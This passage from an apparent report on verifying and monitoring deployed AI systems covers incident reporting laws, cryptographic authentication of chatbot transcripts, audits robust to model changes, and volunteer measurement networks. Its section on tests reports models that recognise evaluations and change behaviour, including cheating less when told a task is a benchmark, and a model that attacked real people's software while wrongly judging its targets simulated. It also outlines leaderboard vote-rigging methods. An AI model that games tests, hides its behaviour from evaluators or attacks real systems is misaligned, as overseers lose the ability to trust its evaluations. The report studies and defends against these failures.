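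Weaker models can also be risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold in California's SB 53, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The law requires a yearly review of its thresholds from 2027.

These laws cover companies like OpenAI, so the threshold did not exclude the breach at Hugging Face. GovAI's changes would bring that breach into the record, and Matias and Zhang's would bring in the worm and perhaps the pharmacy's chatbot. Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. An independent investigation would therefore need preserved logs as well as an agent's own explanation.

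### Burden, lawsuits, secrecy and floods of reports

The burden of reporting is a weak objection to the existing state laws, which require little more than a date and a summary. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by letting companies send a simple notice first and a full report after they have contained the problem. Less urgent matters could wait for periodic reports. The objection is stronger against Matias and Zhang's proposal, which could apply to a small pharmacy as well as OpenAI. They recognise this and call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A small deployer could reasonably send a short form and its logs, and leave the technical analysis to the model's developer.

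Legal exposure is a more serious concern because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what engineers knew and when is useful to anyone suing the company. Bot Mutiny lists a nonprofit's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI, the defendant, calls meritless. It also lists reported demands by the Federal Trade Commission for documents on safety incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme and penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. The protection should be narrow. Victims can still sue if it bars the report as evidence but lets them prove the same facts from other records.

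Secrecy is partly justified because a detailed report may reveal trade secrets or help someone copy an attack. Government agencies can keep those details confidential and still share them with officials who need them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, since the federal government usually handles national security threats.

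The risk of too many reports depends on how the law defines a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines it as an event that could have caused harm but didn't, which would cover many agent errors. Suppose a company runs five million agent tasks a day, and one in 10,000 breaks a minor rule. It would have to file 500 reports a day. If one in 1,000 of those errors reached a computer outside the company, a duty to report only those would produce one report every two days. The company could send the rest as monthly totals. The mostly voluntary scheme that Gailmard and colleagues prefer would also avoid too many reports, but it might miss the near misses that companies find most embarrassing.

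### What outside monitors gain

Independent monitors can't check confidential reports, but the duty to report can still help them. Monitors can send their own evidence to the authorities, who may be able to demand logs that outsiders can't see. California's reporting channel is open to the public, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The AI Office has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

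Under a confidential system, a lack of reports is hard to interpret, because companies may have had no incidents, judged every incident to be below the threshold, or ignored the law. At the August hearing, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the breached companies and government evaluators.

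Short public summaries would let monitors estimate how many incidents both they and the government miss. Suppose a monitor has a list of 40 agent break-ins, the government publishes summaries of 25, and 10 appear on both lists. If appearing on one list makes an incident no more likely to appear on the other, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 25}{10} = 100$$

The government would then have received reports of about a quarter of the break-ins. In practice, a company may report a break-in because it was in the news, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Even this rough calculation isn't possible with California's annual totals, because nobody can match incidents without dates and descriptions.

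A summary should therefore cover what kind of system was involved, what it did, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and who discovered the problem. It should also give separate dates for the event, its discovery, and the report. Anthropic took roughly two months to notice the false police tip. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay, but the three dates would have revealed it.

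Publication also lets other experts question a company's account. After OpenAI's first announcement, outside researchers asked how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received and whether there had been earlier warning signs. The answers would help other developers judge whether the same thing could happen to them. A summary could include many of these answers without describing the software flaw in enough detail for someone to exploit it.

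## Proving that a record is genuine

A company and an outside monitor can argue indefinitely about an incident if each suspects the other's records. Suppose the consumer group publishes a transcript in which the pharmacy's chatbot tells a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. The pharmacy can reply that he invented the answer or that someone altered the transcript. If the group then tests the chatbot and it does well, customers may still be using a different system from the one the group tested, or the chatbot may have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested.

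No single method answers all four doubts, and several methods work only if the company helps.

| Doubt | Method | Who must cooperate | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer invented the output | Provider's signature | The provider | That nobody stole the signing key |
| The observer invented the output | Notarised web session | An independent notary | That the notary and the observer didn't collude |
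| Someone altered the record later | Hash in a public log | A log operator | That people compare copies of the log |
| Users get a different system | Hardware attestation | The provider | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Users get a different system | Cryptographic proof of inference | The provider | The mathematics and the checking software |
| The system behaved differently because of the test | Comparison with real use | Users or the provider | That the two sets of tasks are comparable |

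The statistical tests for a changed model also address substitution, and need no help from the provider, but they give probabilities instead of proof.

### Hashes and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the consumer group publishes the hash of a transcript in March and the transcript itself in June, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed.

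The hash doesn't disclose the text, so the patient's words can stay private in the meantime. If a record is very short, an outsider could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the record before hashing prevents this.

A network can use the same method to prove that it didn't swap its test questions after seeing the answers. It publishes a hash of the questions before a round and the questions themselves afterwards.

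A group that keeps the hashes on its own website could quietly replace one. An append-only log makes any deletion or change detectable. The best-known precedent is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, and major browsers now reject most certificates that lack evidence of logging. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they make it very hard to do so in secret.

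#### Checking one record among a million

Such a log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. The hashes of the individual records form the bottom row. The operator joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash remains. The operator signs and publishes this last hash, called the root.

Suppose a log has eight records with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$, and the consumer group wants to prove that its transcript is record 3. The operator supplies three hashes: $h_4$, the joint hash $h_{12}$ of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash $h_{5678}$ of records 5 to 8. The pharmacy hashes the transcript itself to get $h_3$ and then calculates

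$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_{12},\, H(h_3, h_4)),\; h_{5678}\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. If the result matches the published root, the transcript is in the log. Had anyone changed a word of it, $h_3$ would be different, and so would every hash above it.

Doubling the number of records in the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) records has 20 levels, so 20 hashes are enough. They take up 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the records' hashes would take up about 34 million bytes.

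A similar proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the consumer group and another to the pharmacy. The group and the pharmacy would discover this if they compared roots, or if independent witnesses countersigned each root before anyone relied on it.

An inclusion proof shows that a record existed by a certain date, but not whether the record is true or what the observer left out. An observer could still log only the worst of many answers. To prevent this, a network could require observers to register the number of attempts beforehand and log every answer, so that missing answers would be visible.

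### Showing that a server sent the text

A browser's encrypted connection to the pharmacy assures the user that the answers come from the pharmacy's server. A recording of that connection won't convince anyone else, because the browser and the server share the same secret keys. The user could use those keys to encrypt a fake answer that looks just as authentic.

A digital signature solves this problem with two keys. The provider signs the question, the answer and the time with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing costs almost nothing, and the provider can't plausibly deny the answer later. But a provider has little reason to give better evidence to people who may complain. A signature is also valid even if the signed text is false, for example because the provider named the wrong model. And if the pharmacy's app edits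 the answer after the AI company signs it, the signature covers words that the customer never saw.

Notarised web sessions don't need the provider's help, because the server handles them like any other visit. In systems such as the open-source TLSNotary, an independent notary helps set up the connection, and the user and the notary each hold only a share of the secret keys. Neither share is enough to forge an answer, and the notary can't read the conversation. The notary then signs a statement about the encrypted data, and the user chooses which parts of the text to disclose.

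The method fails if the notary and the user conspire, so a sceptic may want to choose the notary. The user also has to set it up before the conversation starts. The man with the ulcer took only a screenshot, so he can't notarise his conversation now. But if the pharmacy's site still displays his old conversations, he can notarise a visit to that page.

Like a shared chat link, a notarised session may omit settings or instructions that shaped the answer. A user can also black out an earlier message that provoked the answer, so readers should treat blacked-out passages with suspicion.

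### Hardware attestation

A signature or a notarised session identifies the server but not the model running on it. An attestation is a signed statement about the software that ran, and a protected part of the server's processor can produce one:

1. As the server starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads.
2. Someone who wants to check the server sends it a new random number.
3. The processor signs the random number together with the hash, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
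4. The checker verifies the manufacturer's key and compares the hash with that of the software an auditor has examined.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement. The software also has to hash the model's parameters, or it could load a different model without detection. The attestation has to be tied to the connection that carries the answers, or the provider could attest one machine and answer customers from another.

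Attestation requires the provider to use suitable hardware and let someone inspect its software, because outsiders learn very little from a hash of an unknown program. The model still runs at close to its normal speed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, notes that attestation depends on trusting the hardware. This is its weak point, because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, often by tampering with a machine in their possession. An AI company may have that kind of access to its own servers, so attestation protects better against a careless provider or a dishonest reseller than against a company with the skill and motive to attack its own machines.

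For the pharmacy chatbot, the attested software would have to include the pharmacy's instructions and document store. An attestation of the AI company's model alone would not cover the outdated leaflet.

### Proofs of model inference

Cryptographic proofs replace trust in hardware with mathematics. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, $W$, which works like a hash. For a prompt $x$ and a random seed $r$, it then proves that the answer $y$ satisfies

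$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $F$ is the calculation that the model performs. The checker needs neither the parameters nor the computing power to run the model. If the proof also discloses nothing about $W$, it is a zero-knowledge proof. That matters to companies whose parameters are trade secrets.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. A prover can instead check a finished answer in one pass, so the estimate exaggerates the advantage of newer systems, though they are still much faster.

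| System | Model | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | Slow for a small model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Doesn't hide the parameters |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second | Checks only one token by default |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The other two come from Solberg, whose company, MoonMath.ai, developed Sable. Anthropic developed FlashProve. Both newer systems ran on a single graphics processor.

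FlashProve handles a much larger model and hides its parameters, although each token uses only about 16 billion of them. It works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default it checks only that the next token is the model's most likely choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard. A provider could cut an answer short, and the proof would still be valid for the shorter answer. The pharmacy's customers could be harmed if the missing text were "but not if you take warfarin". Sable checks the whole answer, including where it stops and the random choices made in generating it.

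Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text. The proof fills about 135 mebibytes, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so enough of them could expose a secret model's parameters. Solberg estimates that it would take about 20,000. Sable therefore suits models whose parameters are already public.

Sable also can't prove the output of a model as companies normally run it, because a proof needs an exact calculation and the rounding on ordinary servers varies. It therefore uses a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to customers. In a test on ordinary text, the most likely token in the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's 86.3% of the time. For two other models, scores on standard knowledge and maths tests were within 1.7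 percentage points of the originals.

Vendors publish many of the proving speeds, so independent measurements are useful. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated a measurement for a model with 270 million parameters and proved 57.1 tokens a minute without a graphics processor, 11% below the reported rate.

#### Checking only part of the work

Providers can reduce the computation a proof requires by proving only a random part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value, then discloses the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But the proof reveals some of the model's parameters, and checking a single path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

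*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the idea to whole layers, the successive stages of a model's calculation. It includes only one run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the timing is only a rough guide. If a model has 80 layers and the provider must prove 8 chosen at random, the check has a 10% chance of catching tampering in a single layer. A provider that swaps the entire model changes nearly every layer and will almost certainly be caught.

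Monitors can also ask for proofs of only some answers. Suppose the pharmacy commits to a log of its 40,000 conversations, and an auditor then picks 100 at random and demands proofs. At Sable's price, those proofs cost $6.40, compared with $2,560 for all 40,000. If another model wrote 5% of the answers, the pharmacy would escape detection about 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). The auditor must choose the sample after the pharmacy has committed to the log, or the pharmacy could use the right model only for those 100.

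This kind of proof links a test to ordinary use. If the tested answers and a random sample of customers' answers match the same commitment, the same model wrote both, though the commitment doesn't show that the model is any good.

### Audits of a company that can change its model

Without attestation or proofs, a regulator that audits a model once has little assurance that the company will keep using that model. Chauvin and colleagues note that regulators typically assume it will. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether an auditor could choose questions that would keep the result accurate even if the company later changed its model.

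They studied models that give yes-or-no answers, such as loan approvals, and a measure called demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. Let $h^*$ be the company's model, $S$ the set of cases the auditor asks about, and $\mathcal{H}(h^*, S)$ all the models in a known family that give the same answers as $h^*$ on those cases. If $\mu(h)$ is a model's difference in approval rates and $\hat{\mu}$ is the auditor's estimate, the audit is manipulation-proof to within $\epsilon$ if

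$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}(h^*, S)} |\mu(h) - \hat{\mu}| \leq \epsilon$$

The company can't move the true difference more than $\epsilon$ from the estimate without contradicting an answer it has already given.

Random sampling doesn't provide this guarantee. Suppose one group has 200 loan applicants, and the auditor already knows the other group's approval rate. The auditor asks about a random 100 of them, finds that 50 were approved, and estimates a rate of 50%, which is about right. The company could then change the rate without contradicting any of its answers to the auditor. Approving all of the other 100 applicants would raise the rate to 75%, and rejecting them all would lower it to 25%.

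The auditor can do much better if the company has to use a simple kind of model. If the model approves everyone above some cutoff on a scale from 1 to 1,000, the auditor can find the cutoff with ten well-chosen questions, since each can halve the range. The company then can't change any decision without changing an answer the auditor could check again.

Yan and Zhang generalise this approach. Their auditor tracks every model that fits the answers so far and picks the question that minimises the number of further questions needed in the worst case. It stops when the remaining models differ by at most $2\epsilon$ and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer questions, but working out the best next question is computationally intractable. They offer a practical randomised method that needs somewhat more questions.

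The guarantee holds only if the auditor knows the family of models and the population of applicants, and the replacement model belongs to the same family and still gives the old answers to the audited cases. If the company may use any rule at all, choosing questions cleverly doesn't help. In the loan example, the company could change its decision on any applicant the auditor skipped, so the auditor would have to ask about 90% of the group to guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies this problem for auditors with a fixed number of questions and derives lower bounds on the manipulation that remains possible.

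A chatbot meets almost none of the conditions, because it writes free text, its answers vary at random, and its developer can retrain it to change some answers without changing others. No list of test questions can guarantee its future behaviour, so a monitor has to either repeat the test or use attestation or proofs to show that the system hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise tests

Even an unchanged system may behave differently in a test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite two precedents from before modern AI for engineers tailoring a product to a test: Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, and a dispute in the 1990s over Sun Microsystems' results on a software benchmark called CaffeineMark. An AI company could likewise give known testers a better version, which is one reason to test from ordinary accounts and to check answers that real users received. A language model may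 also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer never intended this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of one test's episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

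The 96% figure counts the cases where the model raised the question of whether it was in a test. The model didn't necessarily conclude that it was, or change its behaviour, in all of them. This result would be more informative next to the same figure for real use, since a model that suspects a test everywhere can't treat tests differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

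Anthropic has tried to measure whether such suspicions affect what a model does. Investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for not reporting how the choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe.

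The evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

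OpenAI found the opposite pattern when it compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and a false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. This may explain the result with Fable 5.2, because the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured.

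A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

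No signature or proof can show how a model would have behaved outside a test, so monitors have to compare tests with real use, as OpenAI did with its own records. Outsiders can try this on a smaller scale with donated conversations. They find real questions that resemble their test questions, then have raters judge both sets of answers without knowing which is which. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of the tests and 4% of the real conversations, the test probably makes it look too safe, though the real questions may have been harder.

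### Sixteen authenticated transcripts

Suppose the pharmacy uses every available method, signing each answer, logging its hash, and proving which model wrote it. The consumer group then collects 16 undisputed transcripts in which the chatbot told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe. Hospital records show that all 16 patients later had serious bleeding.

The transcripts still don't show that the advice caused any particular patient's bleeding. If 400 patients received the advice and it doubled their risk, as in the registry example, it caused about 8 of their 16 bleeding cases, but the transcripts don't show which 8. A doctor might learn more by asking each patient how much ibuprofen they took and when.

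The group also knows that the chatbot gave the dangerous advice 400 times only if someone has reviewed all of the pharmacy's conversations. If it found the 16 patients through complaints, it could have received the same transcripts whether the chatbot gave that advice 400 times or 4,000 times. Authenticating the transcripts confirms that the chatbot gave the advice at least 16 times, but not how many other patients received it and never complained.

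## Running a distributed measurement network

The consumer group's 16 authenticated transcripts all came from people who had complained. A measurement network could search for bad answers systematically by having hundreds of volunteers ask planned questions from their own accounts. Internet engineers have run similar networks for more than a decade, and their experience shows what such a network needs and how it can go wrong.

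### Three networks that measure the internet

RIPE Atlas tests how well traffic travels across the internet. The RIPE NCC, a membership body that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, started it in 2010. Volunteers plug a small device called a probe into their home or office network, or run equivalent software. They earn credits while the probe is online and can spend them on measurements from other people's probes.

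Measurement Lab (M-Lab), founded in 2009 by Google, academic researchers and a US think tank, keeps its servers in data centres, and members of the public run speed tests against them from a browser. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), founded in 2012, looks for censorship. Its app tries to open a list of websites from a volunteer's connection and compares the results with those of a control server elsewhere.

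| | RIPE Atlas | M-Lab | OONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | 12,000–13,000 probes | Hundreds of servers, millions of tests a day | Over a billion measurements from more than 200 countries and territories |
| Hosts | Volunteers and network operators | Data centres, with users starting the tests | Volunteers with phones or computers |
| What it measures | Delays, routes, address lookups | Connection speed and delay | Blocked websites and apps |
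| Data | Public, through a website and an API | Public, including raw files | Public, usually soon after the test |
| Main funding | RIPE NCC members' fees, sponsors | Google, other partners, grants | Grants, including US government money |

Each network has produced misleading data. Holterbach, Pelsser and colleagues (2015) found in *Quantifying Interference between Measurements on the RIPE Atlas Platform* that one user's tests could slow another's on the same probe and delay some by up to an hour. RIPE Atlas also has far more probes in Europe and North America than elsewhere, so its global averages mostly reflect those regions.

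Cogent, an internet carrier that M-Lab was measuring, caused M-Lab's best-known error. In early 2014, Cogent had congested links to several US providers and began prioritising some customers' traffic. This included traffic from M-Lab's servers on Cogent's network, so their test speeds jumped while other traffic stayed slow. M-Lab explained the anomaly later that year.

OONI has difficulty identifying censorship because websites can fail to load for many other reasons. *Where The Light Gets In* (Yadav, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) studied nine Indian internet providers and called OONI's tool "grossly inaccurate" at detecting censorship there. OONI labels unexplained failures "anomalies" and confirms blocking only when it has stronger evidence, such as a known government block page.

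### What carries over to AI

A network for monitoring AI systems could copy much of this design by giving every volunteer the same software, scheduling tests centrally and publishing results by default. It could also adopt RIPE Atlas's credits, so that a hospital that runs tests for others earns tests of its own. If one volunteer's chatbot gives a strange answer, a second volunteer with a fresh account can ask the same question within minutes, which is equivalent to the check that OONI's control server provides.

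In Cogent's case, M-Lab's tests accurately measured traffic that got better service than ordinary traffic, so running more tests would not have corrected the error. AI monitors' test accounts might also get better service than ordinary accounts, even if no one intends it.

Other features of network measurement don't carry over. A probe records a delay in milliseconds, which needs no interpretation, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. In the EBU and BBC study, checking one answer could take hours. An extra network test costs almost nothing, while AI answers use up a subscription allowance or an API budget. A chatbot's answer may also depend on the account's age, plan, settings and saved conversations, so a network has to record these along with the place and time.

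Government institutes have tried coordinating on a small scale. According to the AI Security Institute, nine members of an international network, including Kenya, Japan and the European Commission, took part in the network's third joint exercise. They tested AI agents in eight languages and checked AI graders against human ones. The exercise aimed to improve shared testing methods, not to continuously monitor products in use.

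### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. If the failures are independent, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

where $p$ is the failure rate. For $p = 0.0001$, that is about 30,000 tests.

Detecting a change takes many more. Let $p_1$ be the rate in the first period and $p_2$ the rate in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs about

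$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the rate doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the formula gives about 235,000 tests per period. With that many tests, the network would find, on average, about 24 bad answers in the first period and 47 in the second. With 30,000 tests per period, it would find an average of 3 and 6, a difference that chance often produces.

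| Failure rate | Tests to see one failure (95% chance) | Tests per period to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

If 400 volunteers each ask 50 questions a month, they need nearly a year to complete 235,000 tests. The company will probably have replaced the model by then. A program could send the questions through an API in a day, but it would be testing the model without the pharmacy's instructions and document store.

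Grading the answers costs more than running the tests. People would need about 19,600 hours to grade 235,000 answers at five minutes each. Suppose an AI grader catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The network would need about 294,000 tests to make up for the missed failures, but people would need only about 250 hours to read the 3,000 or so flagged answers. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers to verify the 80% figure.

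A network can run fewer tests by asking questions that are more likely to cause failures. If a system fails on one in 100 questions about blood thinners, about 2,300 tests per period are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The result applies only to those questions, and the network would need exposure data to turn it into a rate for all conversations.

### More volunteers or more questions

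The calculations assume that every test gives new information. Suppose that failures depend entirely on wording, and that one possible question in 10,000 always produces a dangerous answer. If 400 volunteers all ask the same 100 randomly chosen questions, the chance that the set includes a dangerous one is about 1%. Recruiting another 4,000 volunteers to ask the same questions doesn't change that. If the original 400 each ask 100 questions that no one else asks, the network tries 40,000 questions and has a 98% chance of finding a failure.

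Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, because a bad question may fail on some attempts and not on others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, $\rho$, between answers to the same question. When volunteers ask each question $m$ times, $n$ answers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 300 volunteers who all ask the same 100 questions collect 30,000 answers that are worth only about 970. Doubling the number of volunteers raises that to 985, and no number of volunteers can take it past 1,000. The original 300 could instead spread their 30,000 attempts over 3,000 questions, with 10 attempts at each, and the answers would be worth about 15,800.

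The network still needs to ask the same questions in different places to find out, for example, whether the pharmacy serves a different version in Spain. A sensible plan therefore has a small common set of questions for comparing places and accounts, and a large changing set for finding rare failures.

Recruiting volunteers from different backgrounds also helps if they write their own questions. *The Watchtower Imperative* points out that companies' internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. A network of 10,000 software developers could have the same blind spot. Retired people who take warfarin would probably phrase questions in ways the developers never considered.

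### Fake, copied and coordinated contributions

Anyone who can join a volunteer network can also join under many false identities to gain more influence, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A competitor of the pharmacy could register 100 accounts and submit invented bad answers, or the pharmacy's own staff could submit invented good ones.

Carelessness is more common in paid work, since a participant can save time by copying an earlier answer. Exact copies are easy to find, because chatbots rarely write the same long answer twice. Participants who have a cheaper chatbot write the answers are harder to catch. Notarised sessions would show that the text came from the right website, but would also make volunteering more difficult.

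#### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, shows how much a few dishonest participants can achieve. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A five-point lead means that A should win only 50.7% of the time. If a model has won 50.7% of 10,000 votes, about 140 extra losing votes bring it down to 50%. When several models have similar ratings, that could move it down several places.

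The models' names are hidden to prevent such voting, but in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could still identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In their offline simulation, an attacker needed roughly a thousand votes to change the rankings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to hundreds in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Their attacker also votes in contests that don't involve the favoured model, for example against a rival just above it.

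Both studies used historical or simulated votes, so they don't show that anyone rigged the real ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators on defences. The operators already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and they were adding logins and tests to exclude bots. These defences make an attack more expensive, but a company with a product to sell might still pay for one.

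Unequal access can distort a ranking even without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Companies can use this data to tune their models to voters' tastes.

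Private testing also lets a company benefit from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated variant will, on average, score about 20 points above its true level. The operator could remove this bonus by counting only votes cast after release.

The operators replied that they had disclosed their policy on pre-release testing in March 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that they published scores only for models the public could use. They also disputed several of the paper's figures. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. But the reply doesn't settle the complaint about fairness, because a small laboratory may be allowed to submit 27 variants but unable to afford them. A monitoring network could avoid this dispute by publishing how many versions of each product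 it tested and all their scores, including those of versions the company withdrew.

#### Duplicates, known answers and reputation

Volunteer computing projects have long had to deal with bad contributions. BOINC, the software behind SETI@home's search for alien signals, can send the same job to several computers and compare the results. A network that monitors AI systems can similarly give each saved answer to three graders and accept the majority view. If 10% of graders are dishonest and all vote the same way, they form a majority on about 3% of answers. If an attacker adds enough accounts to raise the dishonest share to 20%, that figure rises to about 10%.

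Giving two volunteers the same task is a less effective check for cheating when the task is to collect an AI system's answers. Two honest volunteers can ask the same question and get different answers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that one of them cheated.

The network runs known-answer checks on graders by mixing in items whose correct labels it has already settled. A grader who guesses "safe" or "dangerous" at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting all ten of ten such items right. To check the people who collect answers, the network could run a dummy chatbot with a planted fault and see who fails to report it.

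A reputation system gives more weight to contributors who have been reliable in the past, so the network can duplicate less of their work. However, a patient attacker can behave well for months before cheating. Scoring people by how often they agree with the majority is also risky, because the only volunteer in Kenya may be the only one who receives a faulty version of the system. The network should investigate a result that disagrees with the majority before it lowers anyone's score.

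| Defence | Extra work | Who can still get through | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three graders per answer | Three times the grading | People who collude | More strangers read each private conversation |
| Known-answer checks | About 11% if one item in ten is a check | People who recognise the checks | The network has to keep some questions secret until it retires them |
| Reputation | Little | Patient attackers | Contributors need a lasting identity |

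The loss of anonymity matters most to people who take risks by contributing, such as an employee who tests their employer's chatbot. OONI's volunteers face harsher risks in countries that punish people for investigating censorship, and OONI has worked on anonymous credentials. These let volunteers prove they have a good record without revealing which past measurements were theirs.

### Agreeing on the criterion first

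People can draw opposite conclusions from honestly collected data. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, followed people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for two years. ProPublica published its data and code, but the dispute over COMPAS continued.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
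| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, overall | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica and the developer, Northpointe, both did their arithmetic correctly, but ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first row, while Northpointe based its defence on comparisons like the second.

More data would not have settled the matter. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together:

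$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

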